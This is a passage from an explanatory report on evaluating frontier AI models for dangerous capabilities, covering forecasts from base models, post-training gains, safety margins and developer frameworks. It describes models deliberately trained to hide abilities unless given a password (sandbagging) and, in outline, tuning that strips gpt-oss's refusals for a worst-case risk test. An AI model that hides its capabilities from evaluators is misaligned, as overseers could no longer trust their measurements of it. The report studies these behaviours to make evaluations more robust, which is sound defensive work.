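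They use a standard result about reinforcement learning to show how far elicitation can go. Developers often reward good responses while penalising the model for moving too far from its original probabilities. For a given prompt, the ideal outcome of this trade-off is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a correct response has a probability of 0.1% and a reward of 1, and every other response has a reward of 0. With β at 1, the correct response rises only to about 0.3%. With β at 0.2 it reaches 13%, and with β at 0.1 it reaches 96%. A benchmark would record this as a dramatic new ability, although the training has only reweighted what was there. If the original probability were exactly zero, it would stay at zero whatever the reward.

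The formula describes an ideal result that training may never reach, because training can reinforce a correct response only after the model happens to produce it. The formula also treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one problem can change its answer to another.

Li and Liu divide post-training into four regimes, which have different consequences for a base measurement.

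*Demonstration-covered elicitation* applies when the base model already shows the desired behavior fairly often and the training examples cover that behavior well. Following a format is a typical case. Testing the base model with good prompts should give a score close to the finished model's, as it did on the exams used to test GPT-4.

*Tail reweighting* applies when the base model succeeds only rarely. A score from one attempt would badly underestimate the finished model, but many attempts can reveal the ability if the evaluator can recognise success.

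*Barrier-crossing discovery* applies when success depends on a series of unlikely steps, as in long reasoning or tool use. Evaluators may find no successes in as many complete attempts as they can practically sample from the base model. They could test the steps separately, for instance by giving the model the correct result of the first search and asking for the second. But they would still have to test a tuned model to find out whether it can put the steps together.

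In *unsupported regimes*, the model can't produce the behaviour because it lacks something essential, such as information. A low base score is then accurate, and reinforcement learning alone is unlikely to change it. The score stops being accurate once new training data, a search tool or a document in the prompt supplies what is missing, as the abstracts did for the models trained on filtered biology data.

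The type of training does not determine whether post-training creates abilities or brings out existing ones. Imitation can create abilities if the examples come from a stronger model or an extensive search, while reinforcement learning may only change how likely the model is to produce outputs it could already produce. Developers may also have moved some of what post-training used to add into mid-training, so the base model already has it when it is measured.

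Li and Liu offer a way of thinking, but they report no experiments and give no procedure for measuring accessible support. Accessible support depends on the budget. An ability with a 0.1% success rate is accessible to an evaluator who can make 10,000 attempts but not to one who can make only 16.

### Where a base test gives a useful bound

A base model's score comes closest to a true upper bound on its later performance when the test measures factual knowledge. The filtering experiments suggest that a careful test of a base model's knowledge about pathogens should remain fairly accurate, as long as the developer does not later train the model on biology or connect it to a search engine.

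For short problems with answers that software can check, a base model's pass@k at large k is a reasonable guide to what a moderate amount of reinforcement learning will achieve, though evaluators should expect exceptions. Qwen3-8B went well beyond its starting pass@256 with ordinary reinforcement learning, and training on solutions from a stronger model can further raise the limit of what a model can solve. A frontier developer may have no stronger model to use, but it can still train on solutions found through long searches.

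The case that a base model's abilities limit what post-training can produce is weakest for long tasks with tools. The search experiments support this, though they are small or start from tuned models. There is also good reason to expect it, because a model that can sometimes manage each of several unlikely steps will almost never complete them all in one attempt. Serious cyberattacks and research projects consist of many such steps, so a base model's failure at them is very weak evidence about what a heavily trained agent will be able to do.

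The amount of training also matters. Zhai and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for about 55 hours on one graphics processor. In *KARL*, the biomedical score rose from 66.0 to 85.0 over three rounds and had not levelled off. Cai and colleagues cite research in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded what models could solve. A base model result that bounds the abilities of a lightly tuned model may not bound those of a model trained for months, so evaluators who rely on such a result need to specify how much post-training it is meant to cover.

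## Predicting the finished model from the base model

If base models with higher scores reliably become better finished models, evaluators can use the base score to forecast the finished model's performance. This forecast can be useful even if the base score sets no upper limit on that performance. Researchers have looked for good predictors in the base model and in early reinforcement learning.

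### Recognising a good answer

Li and colleagues wanted a test that developers could use to choose which of several base models to tune. Base models are bad at answering open-ended questions, so their method, Rubric-based Discriminative Evaluation (RuDE), tests whether a model can tell good answers from worse ones. It is based on the hypothesis that a base model needs to change less during tuning if it already assigns a higher probability to good answers.

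RuDE starts from a question and a rubric, which is a list of criteria for judging the answer. In one example, an emergency doctor asks about new guidelines on cardiac arrest. An answer earns points for stating that the recommended depth of chest compressions hasn't changed, and loses points for claiming that vasopressin alone should replace epinephrine. Gemini 3 Pro writes an answer, and GPT-4.1 checks it against every criterion. Gemini then revises the answer and GPT-4.1 rechecks it until it meets them all.

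Gemini then writes a worse answer that breaks a chosen number of criteria, from one to five, and meets the rest. GPT-4.1 checks that it does both. For the doctor's question, the worse answer might recommend vasopressin instead of epinephrine but otherwise be as good as the first. The two answers are about the same length so that their probabilities can be compared fairly.

The base model gets two worked examples, then the two answers in random order. Its score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the better answer a higher probability. Li and colleagues made 28,683 pairs covering complex instructions, creative writing, and the fields of medicine, law and finance. In a sample of 100 pairs, human reviewers agreed with the automatic labels 92% of the time.

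The team tested 16 base models, ranging from 4 billion to about a trillion parameters, and compared the results with how well the tuned versions answered open-ended questions. The correlation was above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Scores on knowledge tests such as MMLU correlated only weakly with performance on the medical questions.

Li and colleagues also trained three of the base models with reinforcement learning on medical questions for 200 steps. Before training, Qwen2.5-14B had scored 63.6% on the medical pairs, Qwen3-4B 53.9% and Qwen2.5-7B 40.7%, and the models ranked in the same order after training. The 4-billion-parameter model finished ahead of the one with 7 billion, which a ranking by size would not have predicted. With only three models, though, a random ranking would be right one time in six.

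The correlation across all 16 models is better evidence, but it may partly reflect size. Larger models tend to do better both before and after tuning, so a test can correlate well across models of such different sizes and still be poor at telling apart two models of similar strength.

Some of the scores are also strangely low. Seven of the 16 models scored below 50% on law and finance, about what choosing at random would give. In a side experiment, the team paired the best and worst of 32 ordinary answers to each question, instead of using a deliberately worsened answer, and one base model got as few as 7% of the pairs right. Ignorance alone can't explain a score so far below chance. The model may have failed to handle the format, or superficial features of the worse answers may have made them more probable. RuDE could still be a good predictor even then, because a model that handles formats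 well may also be easier to tune, but its scores would be a weaker measure of what the model knows.

Li and colleagues describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient for good performance after tuning. A model may recognise a good answer and still be unable to write one. The score also can't predict problems that arise during tuning, such as forgetting or learning to exploit flaws in the reward.

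### A forecasting law for chess

RuDE ranks models but doesn't predict their scores. Shen and colleagues tried to predict scores for their chess models. They pre-trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, then ran reinforcement learning on checkpoints from four of those sizes, between 20 million and 680 million parameters. This gave them 36 runs with different combinations of model size and pre-training data.

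On puzzles of intermediate difficulty, the share a model solved in one attempt rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the computation spent on reinforcement learning:

score = score at a reference amount of computation + slope × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

C is the computation used and C_ref is the reference amount. Each tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of percentage points. With a hypothetical slope of 0.05, a model that solves 30% of the puzzles would solve 35% after ten times as much training and 40% after a hundred times as much.

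Both parts of the formula depended on pre-training. Models with a lower validation loss on human games scored higher at the reference amount. The slope was steeper for models trained on more games, and slightly steeper for larger models. A developer could therefore estimate the whole line before starting reinforcement learning.

Validation loss also tracked puzzle scores more closely as training went on. Their rank correlation was 0.93 at the smallest amount of reinforcement learning the team considered and 0.99 at ten thousand times that amount. Loss predicted scores less precisely just before reinforcement learning, when the models had only been through imitation training. A base measurement that seems to predict early results poorly may therefore still predict later ones well.

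To check the law, Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time, fitted the law to the other 35 and predicted the missing one. The typical error was 1.0 percentage point when they used the model's measured loss, and 1.9 points when they also had to predict the loss from the model's size and training data. In a harder test, they left out every run of one model size. The error was between 1.3 and 1.7 points for each of the three smaller sizes but 4.8 points for the largest. Predicting the largest size is the most like forecasting a frontier model, because developers usually want to know about a model larger than any they have trained.

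The law was better at predicting how high a run's scores would be than how they would change. When Shen and colleagues had to predict the loss too, the forecast for at least half the runs fitted worse than a flat line at the run's own average score. They explain that some runs barely improved, so even a small error was large compared with the change.

A straight line also can't continue forever, because no model can solve more than 100% of the puzzles. On the easiest puzzles, the stronger models were already levelling off, and their slopes no longer followed the pattern. Chess also differs from ordinary language. The models used a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, software could check every move exactly, and the puzzles required no knowledge of the world. Shen and colleagues say their numbers are not quantitative predictions for language models.

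The study included one check outside chess, using a language model with 1 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Each of 14 checkpoints saved during that training then went through imitation training and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. On 500 held-out problems, checkpoints with lower validation loss again scored higher after reinforcement learning, and those with more pre-training improved faster. This is encouraging, but because all 14 checkpoints came from one training run, it doesn't show that validation loss can predict the order of models from different developers, whose data and architectures differ.

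### Reinforcement learning on early checkpoints

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* describes a similar experiment, in which the researchers skipped imitation and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K's school arithmetic problems with one attempt at each. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 18%.

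The checkpoint reached 18% on arithmetic after training, although its earlier score of 2% might have suggested that it was useless at the task. Some of the gain may reflect formatting, since the reward also covered formatting and the two tests used different prompts. The 18% also leaves out failed runs, because the researchers reported the ones that worked. Between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens, some runs never improved, although they differed from the successful ones only in their random seed. For a risk assessment, the successful runs matter most, because a developer can try again with another seed.

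A checkpoint's pass@k before reinforcement learning was a good guide to its pass@k afterwards, so the researchers suggest using it to predict, with little compute, whether reinforcement learning will work. A forecast based on pass@k also needs to account for the training data. The researchers compared two ways of improving results on the harder MATH problems. Increasing the model to 4 billion parameters raised its scores both before and after reinforcement learning, but it gained no more from reinforcement learning than the smaller model did. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's pre-training made its gain from reinforcement learning much larger.

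The forecast also depends on which post-training method the developer plans to use, so one base measurement can lead to several forecasts. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, so the fall in pass@32 occurred only when imitation training came first. Imitation training also lowered the average score on six general tests by 4 to 8 points, while direct reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged.

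### The reinforcement learning curve

Once reinforcement learning has begun, a developer can also use its early results to predict the later ones. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed an S-shaped curve for this. Scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

- R(C) is the score after an amount C of computation, often in GPU-hours (the number of graphics processors multiplied by the hours they run).
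- R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning.
- A is the ceiling, which the score approaches as C becomes very large.
- C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steep the curve is.

Forecasts of pre-training usually use a power law, but Khatri and colleagues found that the S-shaped curve gave more stable fits. They generally left out about the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run when fitting the curve. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total.

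The curve applies to one base model and one training recipe. In the same experiments, a larger model matched and then surpassed an 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the computation for reinforcement learning. Even for a single model, a better result can be hard to interpret. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that a new recipe may raise the performance ceiling, reach the old ceiling more efficiently or merely change how the test measures the model.

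An invented example shows why early scores may not reveal the ceiling. Suppose that two models both start at R₀ = 0.2 and both have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.7 and a C_mid of 10,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 0.9 and a C_mid of 18,000. After 10,000 GPU-hours, their scores are

first model: 0.2 + 0.5 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.45

second model: 0.2 + 0.7 ÷ (1 + 1.8) = 0.45

The table shows their scores at other points.

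| GPU-hours | First model (ceiling 0.7) | Second model (ceiling 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 4,000 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 20,000 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 100,000 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Up to 10,000 GPU-hours, the two scores stay within 1.6 percentage points of each other. On a test with 500 questions, the standard error of each score would be about 2 points for most of that time, so an evaluator could easily miss the difference. The first model is slightly ahead for most of the early training, but by 100,000 GPU-hours it is 14 points behind.

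Most of Shen and colleagues' chess runs were too short to show where the scores would level off, so they used a straight line instead of the full curve. They could estimate ceilings only for their ten runs with 20 million parameters, and thought larger models would need about ten times as much reinforcement learning. The estimated ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, and differences in validation loss accounted for 90% of the variation between them. If this relationship, so far seen only in these ten small models, held for larger ones, a base measurement could help predict a ceiling that early reinforcement learning doesn't reveal.

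### Testing the forecasts

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested how well the S-shaped curve and the straight line predict later scores. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base with reinforcement learning, one on mathematics problems alone and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both curves to the scores from the first 200 steps. Then they continued training to step 350, by which time they had used nearly twice as much computation, and compared the forecasts with the actual scores.

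Both curves fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly, and they were often nearly indistinguishable until after that point. The model trained on mathematics alone then stayed closer to the straight line. The other model began to level off, so the S-shaped curve forecast its average score better, while the straight line was increasingly too high. Nobody could have chosen the right curve for each model from the fit to the first 200 steps alone. Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically that, under simplifying assumptions, both curves approximate the same learning process over a limited range, so a good fit to early data is only weak evidence for either.

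The forecasts were reliable for mathematics, which both models had trained on, but much less so for coding and planning. They were also more reliable for the average across all the tests than for individual tests. Khatri and colleagues had an easier task, because they tested their curve on new problems of the same kind as the training problems.

Training on one subject can also have unexpected effects on another. Training on mathematics raised the Qwen model's single-attempt success rate on BoxNet, a planning task, from 3.8% to 9.9%. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Gemma 3 model on the same mathematics problems, its success rate on BoxNet fell. A forecast based on either model's result would have been wrong about the direction of the change in the other.

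### Forecasting dangerous capabilities

None of these studies forecast dangerous capabilities, so evaluators have to judge which methods would work for that. RuDE is the easiest to adapt to expert advice, since its medical questions resemble questions about laboratory work. Specialists could write criteria for troubleshooting an ordinary virology experiment, and evaluators could test whether a base model gives a sound diagnosis a higher probability than one with a single mistake.

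Evaluators would have to change RuDE's rubrics, though, because its criteria for good answers include safety, which covers refusing harmful requests. A base model could therefore score highly on questions about weapons by favouring refusals, and evaluators would mistake its caution for skill. The test also needs correct answers to compare. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is limited by the knowledge of the model that writes the answers. That model might refuse to write about dangerous work or get it wrong.

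Forecasts from validation loss need text on the subject being tested, because a general loss figure could easily miss a gap in knowledge like that of the filtered biology models. Evaluators would have to measure the loss on scientific papers about pathogens, or on code with security flaws, and then find out whether it predicts anything about the tuned model. Extrapolating from early reinforcement learning is difficult because developers mostly train on mathematics, code and ordinary office tasks. A test of pathogen knowledge would measure something outside that training, where the forecasts of Cheng and colleagues were least reliable.

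It is easier to predict which of two models will be more dangerous than to predict whether either will cross a capability threshold. Suppose tuned models' scores on some test have a standard deviation of 15 points and correlate at 0.91 with scores on a base-model test. Forecasts from the base-model test will then typically be off by 15 × √(1 − 0.91²), or about 6 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, two models with forecasts of 40 and 60 will finish in the opposite order only about 1% of the time. But the model with a forecast of 60 still has about a 21% chance of scoring above a danger threshold of 65. An evaluator could add a safety margin, but would first need to know the size of the error, and nobody has measured it for hazardous tasks in these studies.

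Improvements in post-training make threshold forecasts even harder. Evaluators can turn a base score into a predicted score only by using results from models that developers have already tuned. If a new technique then adds 10 points to every model, the old ranking is still correct, but every predicted score is 10 points too low. Forecasts can also depend heavily on the ceiling. In the two invented training runs, the models had the same score at 10,000 GPU-hours, but the first would never reach a danger threshold of 0.75, while the second would cross it after 66,000 GPU-hours.

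A developer that can't afford to test all its new base models thoroughly can still use a ranking to start with the one most likely to be dangerous. A ranking can also support a relative capability assessment, which compares a new model with one already judged safe, provided that both go through similar post-training.

Forecasts are probably least reliable for long tasks, such as breaking into a well-defended network. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single failure ends it. A model with a 95% chance of success at each step would complete the task about 8% of the time, while one with a 98% chance would complete it about 36% of the time. A forecast that was three percentage points too low for each step would therefore put the finished model's chance of completing the task at less than a quarter of its true value.

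## Measuring what tuning, tools and extra computation add

When forecasts are unreliable, evaluators can apply post-training techniques to the model themselves and measure the gain. This takes more work than testing the base model, and it covers only the techniques they think to try. But if they keep the tasks the same and change one thing at a time, they can also find out which technique produced the gain.

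### Instruction tuning and scaffolds

METR's *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements* (2024) describes an experiment of this kind that started from GPT-4's base model. The team collected 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, building a simple web service and answering questions that required web research. Few of the tasks were dangerous in themselves. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, a limit the team intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needed.

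The simplest scaffold let the model run only system commands and Python programs. With this scaffold and a demonstration in its prompt, the base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The post-trained version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. That gain was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the team's best scaffold.

The team then improved the scaffold, adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions, chose one.

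| Model | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base | Basic | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Basic | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | More tools and a choice of eight actions | 38% ± 6 |

The final gain of 8 points was not statistically significant. If the two errors were independent, the 95% range for the gain would be 8 ± √(6² + 6²), or about 0 to 16 points. The range is probably narrower because both agents attempted the same tasks, but a cautious evaluator would still plan for a gain well above 8 points.

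A scaffold can also lower a score. Two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse with GPT-4 than the basic scaffold did. An evaluator who had used only one of these agents would have underestimated the model.

The firmer of METR's two conclusions was that evaluators should tune a model to follow instructions and act as a basic agent before testing it. The team had spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt, so its 5% score is probably too low, but better prompting would have had to raise the score sixfold to close the gap.

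The team also concluded, more tentatively, that it is hard to add much to a model that is already competently tuned. The evidence for this was limited because they could tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's online service and left out some obvious techniques, such as training the model on human demonstrations. The basic scaffold could also run any program, so the 8 points measure only the gain from better tools. The total gain from tools can be far larger, as it was in the search experiment by Zhai and colleagues.

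New kinds of training have also produced large gains since then. For example, training in long reasoning gave QwQ-32b a much higher AIME score than the ordinary tuned model with the same base. It did not score higher on GAIA, which is closer to the tasks in METR's experiment.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of ten points on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a gain of ten points on a test of factual knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply the training computation to get the same improvement without the technique. The calculation has four steps:

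1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computation C, without the technique.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same amount, with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the amount of training computation that would produce the second score without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues used published results instead of running their own experiments. They looked for small models that had the technique and outperformed larger models without it, which often gave only a lower bound on the gain. In one case, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each school arithmetic problem, and a second model picked the one most likely to be right. Together they outperformed the 175-billion-parameter version answering once. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training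 computation more than 26 times.

The table gives some of their estimates.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pre-training | Computation per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and preference tuning (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |
| Tuning to use a calculator, search and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
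| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| A scaffold that searches through possible actions (LATS) | Over 10 on code | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on arithmetic | 0.05% | 200 times |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because they describe models up to GPT-4 and developers have since trained models to do much of this by default. The costs are still worth knowing, though, because far more people could afford the enhancement than the original model. Most of the techniques took less than 1% of the computation used for pre-training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for GPT-4's pre-training cost roughly $50 million, and 1% of that is $500,000. Some techniques made each use of the model much more expensive, but that would hardly deter someone who needed it to succeed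 only once.

The unit can mislead. InstructGPT's figure of 3,900 comes from human ratings of its responses, and its developers had trained it to improve those ratings. A figure can also be high because extra pre-training barely improves results on a particular test, so even a modest gain looks equivalent to an enormous training run. The unit is meaningless for tasks such as browsing the web, which no language model can do without tools. The gain can also vary with model size. Step-by-step reasoning, for instance, usually helps larger models more, so a figure from a small model may be too low for a frontier model.

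### Adding up the gains

If one technique has a compute-equivalent gain of 5 and another has a gain of 4, using both gives a gain of 20 only if the techniques are independent, meaning that each provides the same gain with the other as without it.

Suppose a model's score rises by ten points for every tenfold increase in training computation. A technique equivalent to a fivefold increase then adds 10 × log₁₀ 5, or about 7 points, and one equivalent to a fourfold increase adds about 6. If the techniques are independent, together they add about 13 points, the same as a twentyfold increase.

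Now suppose the first technique is a calculator and the second is majority voting, in which the model answers a question many times and submits its most common answer. Both correct arithmetic errors. If voting adds only 3 points once the model has a calculator, the two techniques together add 10 points, and their combined gain is 10. If the calculator already corrects every error that voting would have caught, the combined gain stays at 5. Techniques can also reinforce each other. A search tool may be nearly useless to a model until the model is trained to search, and the combined gain from the tool and the training could then exceed the product of their separate gains.

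Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining techniques usually brings diminishing returns, but they found few studies that reported techniques both separately and together. One such study tuned a model on carefully cleaned mathematical and scientific text. On GSM8K, they estimated a gain of 5 from tuning alone and only 6 with majority voting added. On the harder MATH problems, the same estimation method gave gains of 1,700 and 1.2 million, which they considered implausible. The method assumes that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of computation, and that assumption evidently failed here.

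Another case is AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming. Its developers added six techniques, one after another, to a model with a billion parameters, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. But three of the six slightly lowered the score. An evaluator has to test techniques together to learn what they add in combination.

### Removing refusals

Developers usually keep a separate helpful-only version of a model so their own evaluators can test it without refusals. The Frontier Model Forum lists this among common good practices because even attackers with few resources can often get around refusals with a clever prompt or a little tuning.

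Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this test, which was meant to show how much capability an attacker could add to the model and whether the result would surpass what was already available.

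The researchers assumed an attacker who had real expertise in machine learning, good training software, relevant data and at most several million dollars' worth of computing, but could not have trained a comparable model from scratch. They did not release the tuned weights and published only an outline of the method.

Tuning cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero, with little change in its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The effect on measured ability depended on the subject. The release model scored zero on long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, while the tuned model scored above the approximate expert score of 20%. The original model never refused on the cyber tests, so removing refusals could not raise its scores there.

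### Tuning for a particular task

The team then trained the model further in each subject. For biology, they also improved its use of a web browser. They compared the resulting model with a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

On OpenAI's biology tests, the tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and lost to it on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though some of its leads were within the margin of error. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, a skill the training had targeted. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to browsing and removing refusals.

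In cybersecurity, the extra training made very little difference. The score on professional-level hacking challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed any task without hints. Most of the failures had little to do with security. The model misjudged how long its commands would take, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, which may explain why further specialised training added so little. This fits METR's tentative finding about already well-tuned models.

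OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the tuned model did not reach the "High" threshold in either area. In biology, that threshold means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, released that July, as High in biology and chemistry.

The researchers did not tune the other open-weight models, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from those and probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to the danger. They may also have underestimated what an attacker could get from gpt-oss, because their training dataset was fairly small, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not try further pre-training on biology texts, some of which OpenAI had removed or reduced in the original data. They thought further pre-training was unlikely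 to bring an attacker quick gains, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable model whose data OpenAI had not reduced in the same way.

If each new open-weight model is only slightly more capable than the last, every release can pass a comparison with existing models while open-weight models as a group move towards a dangerous level of capability. Wallace and colleagues therefore say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

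### Extra computation at use

The gpt-oss team also tried to improve the tuned models by using more computation on each task. In biology, they had many copies answer the same multiple-choice question and took the most common answer, but this did not help. In cybersecurity, they let the model propose several actions at each step and pick the best, which added at most four percentage points.

Repeated attempts were more promising. Extrapolating from fewer attempts, the team estimated that the model would solve about 75% of the professional-level challenges at least once if it had 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws on a private machine could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

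The team ran gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting throughout, so these modest results show only what more computation added on top of that. They don't mean that extra computation is unimportant. Qwen-3-32b's AIME score more than doubled when Shanghai AI Lab switched on the model's reasoning. An evaluator who reports the gain from extra computation has to say how much computation the model was already using.

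### When tuning recovers a hidden ability

If a model still does badly after all this, either it lacks the ability or the tuning failed to bring it out. Evaluators rarely know which, because they have no independent record of what the model can do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this problem by training models to hide abilities. The models learned to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers then tuned the models without using the password and measured how much of the hidden ability came back.

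For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Tuning on one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password.

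Poor demonstrations, written by the weaker model Llama 7B, worked less well. The locked models surpassed Llama but often remained far below their hidden level, however many examples they saw. An evaluator who uses an old model to write demonstrations for a new one might have the same problem. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude in its tests for weapons and cyber abilities, and they think this weakens the tests' conclusions.

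The researchers used reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. It recovered most of the hidden coding skill. It did much worse in mathematics when the model had learned to imitate a model that hardly ever solved a problem, because there were few successes to reward. A model that had learned to produce random text did not improve.

A base model that scores low because it does not recognise a request resembles a locked model, so a small amount of tuning on good examples would probably fix the problem. Tuning is therefore an easy way to check a low score when human experts can supply the examples. It is much less reliable for tasks that no expert can demonstrate, which may become more common as models surpass human ability.

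Real hidden abilities may also be harder to find. In most of the experiments, the researchers had first trained the model to do the task well, so the skill was probably close to the surface. In a small test where they trained tiny models with the lock from the start, unlocking took two to four times as many examples. They did not study models that resist tuning, or abilities that appear only with new tools or long further training.

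### Setting a safety margin

Every result so far is a lower bound, because someone may find a technique that the evaluators did not try. A developer can allow for this by acting before a model reaches the danger threshold. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and treated the threshold as reached once the model passed half the tasks.

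The size of the margin should depend on which techniques the adversary could use. The Frontier Model Forum suggests sorting a model's failures by cause. Better prompting may fix some of them easily, and particular attackers may overcome others in some circumstances. Only a failure that reflects a fundamental lack of ability is good evidence of safety. An attacker may also combine a model that has good ideas with one that is better at details, and testing either model alone would miss what they can do together.

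The margin also has to cover progress in post-training. Suppose a well-tuned, helpful-only model scores 40 on a test with a danger threshold of 60. The evaluators allow 4 points for random error and 6 for techniques within the attacker's budget that they had no time to try. That leaves 10 points. If new techniques raise the same model's score by about one point a month, it could reach the threshold in ten months. If the developer needs three months to retest the model and strengthen its safeguards, the result should expire after seven months.

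If the evaluators had only a base-model score, the margin would also have to include the gain from post-training, which alone multiplied the success rate by six in METR's experiment.

The rate of progress is the least certain number in the calculation. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to estimate how the gains build up over time on a single base model, but they describe their work as incomplete and say it contains a lot of guesswork. Progress may also come in jumps, as it did when models were trained to reason at length. An expiry date is therefore only the latest date to retest, and a major new technique is a reason to retest sooner. The Frontier Model Forum thinks evaluators may be able to reuse the gains they measured last time for a small update to an existing model, while a larger jump in ability calls for new experiments.

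A rule based on training computation, such as the fourfold trigger in METR's template for developers behind the frontier, would not be enough on its own. A technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 would improve a model more than a fourfold increase in training computation, but might require less than 1% more training, so a developer that tracked only computation would miss the improvement.

An expiry date is also less useful for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall the model after a failed retest. So the margin has to cover all the progress likely while the model is still worth misusing.

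### What developers promised in 2025

Many developers have published frameworks that set out how they will test for dangerous abilities and respond to them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria. The table shows the four criteria most directly relevant to safety margins.

| What the framework should cover | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
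|---|---|---|
| Elicitation that matches realistic attackers | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five developers at 0% |
| How often to repeat the tests | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | Seven at 10% or below |
| The effect of post-training enhancements | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Seven at 10% or below |
| Changes in risk from outside the model | Google DeepMind 50%, Meta 25% | Ten at 10% or below |

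Anthropic earned its score on post-training enhancements by taking widely accessible techniques into account when it judged a model's abilities. Microsoft promised to re-evaluate its models at least every six months to keep up with progress in tuning and tools. Most of the other companies did not explain how such techniques could change their results.

Anthropic was the only developer to specify both a fixed interval between evaluations and an increase in computation that would trigger a new one. Naver, a South Korean company, chose to evaluate every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. The outside changes in the last row include attackers becoming more skilled and elicitation becoming cheaper. A developer that ignores these changes may keep a margin that is no longer adequate.

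The grades measure written commitments, which can differ from what a developer does. OpenAI scored lower than Anthropic and Microsoft on post-training enhancements, yet it carried out the gpt-oss study. The grades also involve judgment and apply only to the framework versions available at the time. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments in later revisions without clear justification, so a good score from 2025 is weak evidence about a framework that its developer has since rewritten.

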